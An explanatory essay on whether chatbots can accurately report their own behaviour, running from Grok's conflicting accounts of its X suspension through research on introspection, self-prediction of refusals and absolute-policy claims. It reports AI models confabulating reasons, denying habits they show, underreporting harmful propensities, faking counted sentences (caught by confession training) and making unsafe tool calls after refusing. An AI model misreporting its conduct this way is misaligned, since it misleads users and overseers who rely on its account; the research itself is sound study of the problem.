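X briefly suspended Grok's account on Monday 11 August 2025. When the account came back, users asked Grok what had happened, and AFP, NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X?* and the Indian outlet BOOM collected its answers:

| What Grok gave as the reason | Reported by |
|---|---|
| It had stated that Israel and the US were committing genocide in Gaza | AFP, NDTV |
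| It had broken X's rules on hateful conduct with replies that people saw as antisemitic | NDTV |
| It had quoted statistics on homicide and race, and many users had reported it (in French) | BOOM |
| Bugs or mass reports (in Portuguese) | BOOM |
| Users had flagged incorrect answers | AFP |
| There was no suspension, and the screenshot was fake | NDTV |

Some of these could be true together. For instance, a post about Gaza might have drawn mass reports. But the last one contradicts all the others.

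X gave no official explanation. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and added that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". He had an interest in playing the incident down, and "dumb error" explains very little. But he was probably right about Grok. The decision happened outside the language model, so Grok had access to the reason only if someone had put it in the system prompt or posted it where Grok could search. Otherwise its explanations were guesses, which varied with the question and the language.

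The guesses were convincing partly because they referred to real events. Grok had posted antisemitic comments in July, and the company had apologised for them. In August, Grok told an AFP reporter that a July update had loosened its filters and that its blunt replies about Gaza had then triggered flags for hate speech. When Grok denied the suspension altogether, it also blamed a July "glitch" for the supposedly fake screenshot. A reader who confirmed that the July incident had happened might then believe the rest.

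Grok gave the Gaza explanation repeatedly, and it may be correct. The repetition adds little evidence, because Grok's first post about Gaza was public and its later answers could have drawn on that post or on other users' discussion of it. Grok also told AFP that Musk and xAI were "constantly fiddling with my settings" to keep it from going off the rails. xAI had published changes to Grok's prompts a month earlier, but Grok's statement also gave a reason for such changes, and Grok had no more access to the company's reasons than to the reason for its suspension.

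## Whether language models can know their own behaviour

Grok's tendency to refuse a request, or to pass it on to an image generator, comes from the language model's own weights, unlike the decision to suspend Grok's account. The model uses the same weights to answer questions about itself, so it might know something about its own behaviour that it didn't get from any text. Researchers have been testing this since 2024, with mixed results, but mostly with questions about grammar, arithmetic or yielding to pressure rather than images.

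### Introspection and privileged access

A model introspects when it reports on itself from its own internal state, not from text about it. A model can say many true things about itself without introspecting. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its developer trained it to say so, without examining its own architecture.

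Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, sets four conditions for introspective awareness:

- The model's description of its internal state is accurate.
- The description depends on that state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- The dependence is internal. A model that reads its own earlier replies and draws conclusions from them doesn't qualify.
- The model registers internally that it is in the state before or while it describes it. Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence of this.

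The dependence condition is the most useful one for assessing a denial. Suppose a developer retrains a chatbot to accept requests for nude images but doesn't change the training examples of how it should describe itself. If the chatbot still answers "I don't make nude images", its denial never depended on its behaviour, even when the denial was true.

Privileged access is a model's ability to predict itself better than an outsider with the same evidence could. Introspection refers to how the model arrives at its predictions, not how good they are. Accuracy alone shows neither, because a model can often be right about itself by assuming it is typical. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, give the example of a model whose answers change in only 5% of cases when someone edits the prompt in a certain way. By always predicting "no change", the model would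 be right 95% of the time without knowing anything about individual cases. They therefore compare each model with a dummy predictor that knows only the overall frequencies, and give credit only for accuracy beyond the dummy's. Similarly, a chatbot that always denied making nude images would be right about most of its conversations, since most people ask for something else.

### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

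Felix Binder and colleagues introduced the standard test for privileged access in *Looking Inward* (2024). It works roughly like this:

1. Researchers give model A a large number of prompts and record how it responds.
2. They fine-tune A on these records, which means training it further, so that it learns to predict its own responses.
3. They fine-tune a different model, B, on the same records of A.
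4. They ask both models to predict A's responses to new prompts.

A typical question gives a hypothetical prompt, followed by "What is the second character of your output?" Suppose A gets 60% of these right and B gets 50% (invented figures). Both learned from the same evidence, so the evidence doesn't explain the ten-point gap. One possible explanation is that A has access to its own internal state.

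Binder and colleagues found such gaps and concluded that models have privileged access to their own behaviour. One of their models also kept predicting itself accurately after they deliberately changed its behaviour, which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised the old records. But the method worked only on simple tasks, and failed on more complex ones and on questions that differed much from the training examples.

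The most serious objection is that B may be a bad stand-in for A. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) points out that two models can differ in their training data and in what they learn easily. A might then predict its own behaviour better than B does without introspecting, simply because B is too different from A. A fair test needs to compare A with another model that is almost identical to it.

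Song and colleagues had such outsiders. They tested 21 open models, some of which were copies of the same model that had started training from different random numbers. They measured each model's preference between two sentences in two ways. The direct way was to read off the probabilities the model assigned to the sentences:

ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The other way was to ask the model which sentence was better English and measure how strongly it favoured each answer. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

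Song and colleagues started with about 1,050 pairs of sentences and analysed the 294 on which the models disagreed enough to be informative. A model's answers predicted another model's probabilities better when the two models were more similar, but they predicted its own probabilities no better than that similarity would explain. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. A second experiment, on which of two words should come next in a text, gave the same result.

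This is good evidence that the models couldn't introspect about their grammar, but it doesn't refute Binder and colleagues. Song and colleagues didn't fine-tune their models, and Binder and colleagues had found strong signs of introspection only after fine-tuning. Song and colleagues also accept that larger, closed models might do better.

More recent attempts at the two-model test have mostly found that models have no advantage in predicting themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict how they would respond to changed prompts, and both improved substantially. But when each model was trained on the other's records, it predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Zeng and colleagues got mixed results. Their Qwen model sometimes explained Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, but Qwen and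 a small OpenAI model each had an advantage in predicting themselves on one task.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports evidence for privileged access. In its experiments, models read another model's explanations of its behaviour and then tried to predict what that model would do. Explanations helped more when they came from the model itself than when they came from a model in another family, even a stronger one. Some of this advantage may have come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce written reasoning. Explaining a particular decision may draw on something that predicting one doesn't. The evidence is mixed, and it would be premature to say that models have no privileged access at all.

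Accurate answers are limited evidence that a model knows its own behaviour. The same correct answer can come from the model's internal state or from a pattern in its prompt, and the answer alone doesn't show which. *Counterfactual Self Reports Not Well Posed* (2026) gave three open models example reports from the wrong source, and the models' own reports shifted towards those examples.

### Models that describe what they were trained to do

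Jan Betley and colleagues' *Tell me about yourself* (2025) provides more encouraging evidence. According to Song and colleagues, Betley's team fine-tuned models to behave in a specific way, such as writing code with security flaws, and then asked the models about themselves. The models could describe the new behaviour, for example with "The code I write is insecure". According to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), nobody had trained them to make such reports.

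This is close to what a user would want from an image chatbot. If a company trained its model to accept requests for nudes, and the model's description of itself changed to match without anyone writing new example answers, its denials would depend on its behaviour.

Song and colleagues suggest a less impressive explanation. The models' original training text may already have linked insecure code with people describing insecure code, so training on the code would have made the description more likely too, without the model needing to examine anything. Even if this is right, the self-report would still change with the behaviour, which is what matters to a user.

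It is less clear how far this ability extends. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions* found that a very small addition to a model's weights could produce this kind of self-description, and that adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity reproduced the full effect. So one simple change might produce both the behaviour and the description of it. But the patterns were specific to each subject, so a model that could describe its insecure code wouldn't necessarily be able to describe its other habits.

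*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that the effect also weakens when the behaviour appears only after a particular trigger. Nudity in image products often depends on something like a trigger, such as an adult setting. A model asked about itself with the setting off might give an answer that applies only when it is off.

### What a model can detect inside itself

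Lindsey tested introspection more directly, by changing a model's internal state and checking whether the model detected the change. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. To find the activation pattern for "all caps", for instance, Lindsey took the activations for a prompt in capital letters and subtracted those for a control prompt. Then, in an unrelated conversation, he told the model that someone might inject a "thought", asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its activations.

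Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. It did this before its text contained any clue to the injection, so it can't have inferred the thought from its own reply. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the concept at the right strength and in the right part of the model. Trials without an injection served as a control, since a model that always claimed to detect something would otherwise seem accurate. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* notes that there were no false alarms on those trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up, told models in the prompt that half the trials would have no injection.

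Another experiment tested whether a model knows what it has just done. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply as if Claude had written it. When asked about the word, Claude said it was an accident. But if he also injected the pattern for "bread" into Claude's activations from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Claude seems to have used its earlier internal state, not just the text, to decide whether the word was its own.

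These are some of the best demonstrations of introspection in language models, but Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm", that the setting is unnatural, and that models often add details about their experience that he couldn't verify. The experiments also cover states that exist inside the current conversation. The share of other users' requests that end in a nude image isn't such a state, so a model could detect every injected concept and still have no information about that share.

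### Asking models how often they would do something

A claim that a model never does something is a claim about frequency. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel tested such claims in *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer* (2025). He asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 for their favourite animal ten times each, in a new chat every time. They chose the octopus in 37 of the 40 chats, including all ten with Grok.

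Schwitzgebel then started new chats by asking the models for their second-favourite animal, and they chose the octopus in 11 of 12. Having already named the octopus, they mostly gave crows or ravens as their favourite. In ten of these chats he asked whether they would have chosen the octopus if he had asked for their favourite first, and they all answered no or probably not. Finally he asked, "What percent of the time would you answer octopus as your favorite animal?" Grok and ChatGPT consistently answered zero or close to it. Claude's estimates ranged from 2% to 25%, and Gemini gave 0% in one chat and 30% in another.

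Grok produced an octopus in all ten chats, which is a small sample but enough to rule out its answer of zero. If each chat independently had probability p of producing an octopus, the chance of ten in a row would be p^10, which is below 5% when p is under about 74%. Grok was therefore denying something it did most of the time under those conditions.

The octopus result may not hold as strongly elsewhere. In *AI loves octopuses*, Sean Harrington asked 22 models for their favourite animal 113 times each. The octopus was again the most common answer, but Schwitzgebel puts its share at only 37%, and a faster version of Grok 4 preferred red pandas and otters. Schwitzgebel wonders whether the models in his own test were influenced by his past behaviour. That would affect estimates of how often models choose the octopus in general, but it wouldn't make Grok's estimate of zero any more accurate for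 the chats he ran.

One could also object that the question is unfair. The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested that "you" in a conversation with a chatbot may best refer to that conversation's thread. On this view, the Grok that preferred crows never said otherwise, because a different Grok had chosen the octopus. Schwitzgebel replies that an accurate model should then have explained that a different question would have produced a different speaker, who liked octopuses best. The objection is even less useful for defending "I never produce nude images", because if "I" means only the current conversation, the denial is true in every conversation that hasn't yet produced a nude, even on a product that makes thousands a day.

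Models make similar errors when predicting their behaviour on coding and arithmetic tasks. Zeng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its code for a problem was to use any of a list of built-in functions. It estimated 92%, predicting that it would almost always use "max", but only one of its five samples used any function on the list. When they added a short misleading statement to a simple arithmetic problem, GPT-5.5's answer changed from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models predicted that their answer wouldn't change. Zeng and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate failures. Across the 18 models they tested, self-reports contained some information about the models' behaviour, but much less than they could have.

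### Self-descriptions compared with conduct

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 chat models human personality questionnaires, then tested their behaviour with tasks such as a card game that measured risk-taking and a set of moral dilemmas that measured whether a model changed its answer to agree with the user. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on humans would predict, when chance would give 50%.

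This comparison is a little harsh, because a model could describe itself correctly even if its traits combine differently from people's. The larger models also did somewhat better, and the largest Qwen model matched the human pattern 82% of the time.

In another experiment, Han and colleagues instructed models to take on an agreeable personality. The models then rated themselves as much more agreeable, but they were hardly any more likely to give in to a user's opinion. An operator could similarly write in the chatbot's system prompt that it never makes nude images. This would probably produce very consistent denials, whether or not it changed what the chatbot did.

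*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) is probably the most relevant study for a claim like "I would not". Blandfort and Pawar tested 12 model configurations from six labs, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine evaluations of behaviour such as bias, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. They first measured how often each model did something under various conditions, such as how often it abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when a user pushed back. They then asked the model to predict its own rates.

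They also asked models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and checked whether other models' answers about themselves would have predicted the target model just as well. The correlations between predicted and measured rates were:

| What the model received | Its answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
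| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Asking a chatbot whether it makes nudes falls in the top row, where the model's answers about itself were almost useless. Seeing the exact questions helped, but it helped just as much when the model was asked about AI in general. The models' answers also correlated nearly as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, learned mostly from text, and apply it to themselves.

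On some evaluations, almost all of the measurable variation was specific to the individual model, so a model with real self-knowledge could have done much better. Newer models were not clearly better. The three frontier models' self-reports scored only 0.02 higher than the smaller models', and the uncertainty in that difference allowed for either a modest gain or a modest loss.

The correlations measure whether a model reports higher rates where its actual rates are higher. A model that gives the same answer everywhere scores zero, even if the answer is right. A chatbot that never made nude images, and always denied making them, would therefore have scored zero too, although Blandfort and Pawar excluded cases where a model's behaviour hardly varied. The models' reports carried very little information about the differences between situations or between models, but this doesn't mean that denials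 are usually false.

They also measured whether the reports were too high or too low, which matters more for a flat denial. For behaviours where a high rate would be harmful, models estimated their own rate at about 15 percentage points below that of AI agents in general. For example, a model that expected AI agents to misbehave 40% of the time might put itself at 25%. On an evaluation called PropensityBench, models denied harmful behaviour almost uniformly, and their self-reports averaged 42 points below the measured rates. A model could similarly underreport how often it makes nude images if its training had presented this as misconduct.

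Blandfort and Pawar found one small sign of self-knowledge. A model's predictions from the exact questions still added a little information after they accounted for how the other models behaved. They caution that this could also come from reading the questions well. Their evaluations covered only text and software tools, so the effects could differ considerably in size for images.

### Training models to report what they have just done

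If models describe themselves poorly, developers could train them to do it better. Some research on this training is promising, but it mainly covers how models describe what they have just done in the current conversation.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) used a very simple version, with a training set of 770 short conversations in which the model answers a factual question, correctly in half and wrongly in the other half. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model always replies honestly. The aim was to make models more willing to admit hidden objectives by training them to admit ordinary mistakes.

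OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write what it calls a confession. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, the model could, when asked, list the ways its latest response had broken its instructions or policies. eWEEK's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* explains that OpenAI scored the confession separately from the main answer. Admitting a violation couldn't lower the answer's score, so the model had less incentive to hide one. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* describes a case where the model had to meet certain counts in its sentences. It added numbers like "(12)" to make it look as if it had counted, but admitted in its confession that it hadn't met the counts.

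In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke a rule and then failed to confess about 4.4% of the time on average. If that is a share of all tests, the proportion of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model broke a rule in half of the tests, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them. In some tests of cheating, the model confessed to nearly 90% of violations. OpenAI calls the method an early proof of concept in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025).

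Confessing that it broke a rule is easier for a model than predicting whether it will break one. The instructions and the answer are both in its input, so it can compare them much as a second reader would, without privileged access to its own workings or knowledge of how often it breaks rules elsewhere. A model could therefore admit every violation in the current conversation and still be wrong about what it does in others.

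When the output is an image, a model may not know everything about even its past actions. If the image generator returned only a confirmation, a model trained to confess could accurately report what it had asked for but miss nudity that nobody had requested. A model that received the finished image could do better if it could recognise nudity.

Training models to predict their own behaviour in other situations is harder. Zeng and colleagues improved the self-reports of three open models with reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward for each good prediction. Some of the improvement carried over to kinds of question the models hadn't practised. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour and found narrower gains, in the kind of prediction the models had practised. Fine-tuning also changed how the models behaved, so a model could end up describing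 how it had behaved before the training.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason for this. When a model answers a single prompt, the computation that produces the answer contains the relevant information, and training might teach the model to report it. But no single computation contains a rate over thousands of conversations. The model would have to learn that rate as a separate fact, which would go out of date whenever its behaviour changed. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why models are better at reporting a specific violation than at estimating how often they commit them.

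### What introspection could add to "I never"

Perfect introspection would help a language model check only part of the claim "I never produce nude images". It wouldn't reveal the operator's policy, the images the product has already made for other people, or what a separate generator can produce, because these are all outside the language model.

The remaining claim, that the chatbot would not make such images if asked, does depend partly on the model's own tendencies. Betley and colleagues' results are a reason not to dismiss the possibility that a model has some access to these tendencies, but users can't assume that it does. The tests on 2026 models suggest that its answer will mostly reflect what AI assistants are like in general, with a bias in its own favour. Two chatbots that behave quite differently could therefore give the same sincere-sounding denial.

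Blandfort and Pawar recommend not treating a model's "I would not" as reassurance. If someone can't measure a model's behaviour directly, they suggest asking it about AI agents in general, or looking at measurements of a similar model. A user worried about nude images would then ask how often image chatbots produce them, instead of whether this one does. The answer would still be a guess about image chatbots in general, and it would miss anything unusual about this one.

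Records of its past behaviour would probably help a chatbot somewhat. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models such records, the correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.19. But when they gave the same records to an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, the correlation was 0.28. An operator with good records could therefore learn more by showing them to another model than by asking the chatbot about itself.

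## How well models predict their own refusals

A model is more likely to describe its own behaviour correctly when asked about one particular request. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse each of a series of requests, many of them harmful, and then gave them the same requests in fresh sessions. Their predictions were right between 80% and 96% of the time, which looks far better than the nearly useless self-reports that Blandfort and Pawar collected.

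### The experiment

Gondil put together 300 requests on ten topics: weapons, drugs, hacking, self-harm, hate speech, fraud, privacy, illegal activities, manipulation and violence. Each topic had 30 requests spread across five levels of harm, from clearly safe educational questions at level 1 to clearly harmful requests at level 5. Ten of the 30 were at level 3, which Gondil called borderline. Every request had two paraphrases, so there were 900 in total.

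Each one went through three steps:

1. The model saw the request and predicted whether it would refuse. It also rated its confidence and the harmfulness of the request, both from 1 to 5.
2. The same model received the request in a fresh session and answered it.
3. An automated classifier labelled the answer as a full refusal, a partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Gondil counted both kinds of refusal as refusing.

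The fresh session matters because it matches how people usually rely on a denial. One user asks a chatbot whether it makes nude images, and another user asks for one in a separate conversation.

Gondil also sorted the requests by how often the model refused them across the different wordings. The models' predictions were accurate in the following percentages of cases:

| Share of wordings the model refused | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
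|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 98.8 | 93.8 | 96.4 | 68.7 |
| 20–40% | 77.8 | 75.0 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| 60–80% | 78.8 | 75.0 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
| 80–100% | 96.5 | 100 | 95.8 | 98.9 |
| All requests | 95.7 | 93.0 | 88.9 | 80.0 |

Accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% on the requests where the model's behaviour varied. This is partly because the model refused one or two of the three wordings of each such request, so if it made the same prediction for all three, it could be right at most 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored about 67%. The Claude models scored somewhat higher, so their predictions must sometimes have changed correctly with the wording.

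Gondil also found that almost no requests had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concluded that models' behaviour is rarely truly ambiguous. But with three wordings, the only possible rates are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, so the experiment could hardly have found requests that a model refuses half the time, even if there were many.

### Hits, false alarms and bias

A model can be wrong about a refusal in two ways, and accuracy treats them the same. Gondil separated them using signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception. It starts with two rates:

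- The hit rate, H, is the share of requests the model refused for which it had predicted a refusal.
- The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of requests the model complied with for which it had predicted a refusal.

A "false alarm" here means that the model predicted it would refuse and then complied. This is the error that matters for a denial, because someone who relied on "I would refuse to make a nude image" would get a nude image. The opposite error is a miss, in which the model predicts it will comply and then refuses.

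The two rates combine into a measure of sensitivity, d′, and a measure of bias, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains these formulas by assuming that the model has some internal amount of evidence that it will refuse, and predicts a refusal whenever that evidence passes a threshold. Then d′ is the distance between the typical evidence for requests it will refuse and for requests it will grant, in units of the evidence's spread. A model with a d′ of zero can't tell the two kinds of request apart. The bias c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two typical values. If c is negative, the threshold is below the midpoint and the model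 predicts refusals too readily.

Gondil reports d′ and c for each model, and the two rates can be recovered from them by rearranging the formulas:

z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(F) = −d′/2 − c

Sonnet 4 had a d′ of 3.51 and a c of −0.42. Its z(H) is therefore 1.755 + 0.42 = 2.175, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 98.5%. Its z(F) is −1.755 + 0.42 = −1.335, a false-alarm rate of about 9%. The same calculation for all four models gives:

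| Model | d′ | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 90% | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 98.5% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 85% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 99% | 22% |

Sonnet 4 distinguished the two kinds of request best, but Sonnet 4.5 was more accurate overall because it raised fewer false alarms. Llama's sensitivity was close to that of the Claude models, but its accuracy was much lower because it predicted refusals for many requests that it then answered.

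The figures for Llama seem inconsistent, though. It correctly predicted its response to only 68.7% of the requests it almost always granted, so its false-alarm rate on those was about 31%, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 22%. Llama has the worst false-alarm rate of the four models on either figure, but the exact number is doubtful.

### How often a predicted refusal failed

Sonnet 4's false-alarm rate of 9% is the share of the requests it granted that it had predicted it would refuse. A user who hears "I would refuse" wants to know how often that prediction turns out to be wrong, which this rate doesn't measure.

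In Gondil's error counts, Sonnet 4 had 60 false alarms and three misses. Together with the two rates, these counts imply that it refused about 236 of the 900 requests and predicted about 293 refusals. It therefore complied with about 20% of the requests it had predicted it would refuse. The figure was about 13% for GPT-5.2 and 7% for Sonnet 4.5. These percentages depend on the mix of requests and would be higher in a test with fewer harmful ones.

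Gondil reports that Sonnet 4 made 27 errors in predicting its responses to 300 borderline (level 3) requests, an error rate of 9.0%. The preprint also gives a refusal rate of 0.3% at this level, which appears to be Sonnet 4's and would amount to a single refusal. If so, at least 26 of the 27 errors were false alarms, and Sonnet 4 was almost always wrong when it predicted that it would refuse a borderline request. A request for a classical painting of a bather is probably closer to the borderline requests than to the clearly harmful ones.

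Errors were most common at level 4, which Gondil called likely harmful. Sonnet 4 seems to have refused 57% of these requests, and it wrongly predicted whether it would refuse for 20.7% of them. Gondil suggests that the models recognised the requests as harmful but had a higher threshold for refusing them.

*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) provides some support for this from a medical model's internal signals. Signs of a safety concern appeared while the model was reading 11 of the 14 requests it refused, and in none of 20 harmless ones. But they also appeared in six harmful requests it went on to answer. Signs of an actual refusal mostly appeared only once the model was writing its reply. A model that used its safety concerns to predict its behaviour would wrongly predict a refusal in cases like those six. The sample was very small, and the researchers didn't ask the model for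 predictions.

Sonnet 4.5's predictions were more accurate when it was more confident, but this was barely true of GPT-5.2 and not true of Llama. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence rating to 85.4% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were right, compared with about 80% of the rest. GPT-5.2 gave its highest rating to 87% of its predictions, but 89.8% of those were right, compared with 88.9% of its predictions overall, and 80% of its errors came at that level. Llama's most confident predictions were right only 76.3% of the time, which was worse than its average. Unless someone has tested a particular model's confidence, a chatbot that says it is completely sure it would refuse may therefore be no more reliable than one that is less sure.

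### Whether the predictions required self-knowledge

Gondil interprets the results as evidence that models have some introspective access to their safety boundaries. The experiment can't establish this because, unlike *Looking Inward*, it had no outside predictor for comparison.

A simple rule that predicts refusal for every request at harm levels 4 and 5, and compliance for the rest, would be right about 93% of the time if Sonnet 4 refused all the requests at level 5, 57% at level 4 and almost none below that. Those rates match its total of about 236 refusals. Sonnet 4's own predictions were 93.0% accurate. The rule uses only Gondil's harm labels and no information about Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 could have done equally well by judging how harmful each request was, which the prediction prompt asked it to do.

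Gondil's results look much better than Blandfort and Pawar's partly because many of Gondil's requests were easy to predict. Almost any chatbot will answer a clearly safe question, and most will refuse a clearly harmful one. The best outside predictor in Blandfort and Pawar's study was the average measured behaviour of other models. Its correlation with the target model's behaviour was 0.53, more than twice that of the model's own best predictions. None of their nine evaluations measured refusals of the kind Gondil studied, so models may still have more self-knowledge about refusals than about their other habits. An inexpensive test would be to have GPT-5.2 predict Sonnet 4's refusals and Sonnet 4 predict GPT-5.2's.

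The definition of a refusal also made a large difference. Claude and GPT-5.2 often gave partial refusals, in which they declined one part of a request but helped with another. When Gondil counted only full refusals, accuracy changed by 15 to 32 percentage points for these models, with GPT-5.2's falling from 89% to 56.8%. Llama's hardly changed, at 79.7%. Gondil writes that the main findings hold under both definitions, but this seems too generous when GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to not much better than chance. For image requests, a partial refusal might be a picture of the bather in a towel. A test of image requests should score whether the picture is a nude, because that matters more than whether the response counts as a refusal.

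The classifier is another weakness. Gondil checked 100 of its labels and found complete agreement on the clearly safe requests, but acknowledges that the boundary cases would benefit from formal human evaluation. Mislabelled answers are most likely in those cases, and the models' accuracy was lowest there. The study is also a preprint by a single author. Its inconsistent figures for Llama are a reason to repeat the study before putting much weight on small differences between models.

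### From one request to "never"

Even if all of Gondil's figures are correct, they cover predictions about single requests, and one exception would make a claim of "never" false.

Suppose a model fails to refuse 7% of the requests it predicted it would refuse, as Sonnet 4.5 did. If the failures are independent, the chance that it refuses all of ten such requests is 0.93^10, or about 48%. For 100 requests, the chance is below 0.1%. Real failures aren't independent, because they cluster around certain kinds of request, but a product with many users will receive plenty of those requests. A model can therefore be good at predicting individual refusals and still be wrong when it claims that it always refuses.

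The model also has less information when it makes a general claim. Gondil's models could read the request before predicting, but a user who asks "Do you make nude images?" hasn't supplied one, so the model has to anticipate what people might request and how it would respond. Jordan found that Claude Opus 5 was poor at a related task, writing questions that it would itself refuse. It produced far fewer usable questions than a method that generated them from examples and screened them. Most of the refusals in that study were to avoid guessing rather than for safety, so the result may not apply to nude images.

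Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, tested claims that are much closer to "never". Mittal asked four models about their policies on 45 categories of harmful request, including whether they made any exceptions and whether the framing of a request mattered. If a model answered that it refused everything in a category, Mittal recorded this as an absolute rule. The models then received requests from public test collections in fresh conversations. These are the results for the absolute rules:

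| Model | Categories with an absolute rule | Average share of requests on which the rule held |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 of 45 | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 of 45 | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 of 45 | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 of 45 | 21% |

The two models that made the most absolute claims followed them least consistently, though four models are too few to establish a pattern. o4-mini was the most consistent, but it declined to describe its policy for 13 of the categories.

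These numbers probably exaggerate how often an ordinary denial would be false. Mittal acknowledges that the questions may have pushed the models towards more absolute statements than usual. Most of the test requests were also reworded versions of a smaller set, some in dialect, with misspellings or in other languages. The classifier searched for fixed refusal phrases, and Mittal's examples of these are all in English, so it may have counted some refusals in other languages as compliance. The models refused far more of the original wordings, between 56% and 94% across all the categories, but that is still well short of never complying.

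Some of the rules that models broke were about harmless requests. DeepSeek stated that it always refused requests involving religious proselytising, then readily wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. Few people would object to the post, but the self-report was still false. Similarly, a chatbot could claim that it never makes nude images, because "nude images" sounds like something it should refuse, and then produce a nude in the style of a museum painting.

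Other research also finds that models' general self-descriptions predict their behaviour poorly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) concludes that self-reports and open-ended behaviour are "largely decoupled" in current models. One of its hypotheses is that training leads models to describe themselves as careful regardless of how cautious they actually are. If so, models would probably say they "never" do something more often than their behaviour justifies.

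### Requests for nude images

Gondil's ten topics did not include sexual content, and accuracy on one topic doesn't reliably predict accuracy on another. The Claude models correctly predicted 98.9% to 100% of their responses to hate speech, while GPT-5.2 correctly predicted 82.2%. Refusal rates also vary by topic. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports non-compliance rates of 92% for requests about sex-related crimes and 47% for requests for specialised advice. Responses are easy to predict on topics where models refuse almost everything. They may be harder to predict for nude images of imaginary adults, because operators' rules differ and people have many legitimate reasons to request such images.

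Gondil's prediction prompt also contained no operator instructions, whereas a commercial chatbot normally has a system prompt. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applied d′ and c to the refusals themselves, with unsafe requests as the signal. Changing the system prompt mainly affected how inclined models were to refuse, and had less effect on how well they distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones. The bias in a model's predictions may change just as easily. *Represented but misread* (2026), which studied models' judgments about texts, describes the threshold as a property of "the model together with the prompt". Sonnet 4's tendency to predict too many refusals might therefore disappear or get worse in a product with different instructions.

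The largest gap is that Gondil's models only wrote text. No study seems to have tested whether models can predict their refusals of image requests. A language model that declines a request in conversation may also still send it to a separate image generator. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) found that five open models made unsafe tool calls for 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in ordinary chat. The tools were for finance, healthcare, education and law, so the rates could be quite different for image generators.

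Models that draw the pictures themselves can also behave inconsistently. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models*, asked eight of them to make edits that were impossible under the task's rules, such as drawing a path through a maze with no open route. The best editing model completed 68.4% of the possible edits but declined only 0.4% of the impossible ones. One model detected that a wall blocked the maze and then drew the path through it. Using a separate model to read the request first helped somewhat, but the combined systems still didn't refuse reliably.

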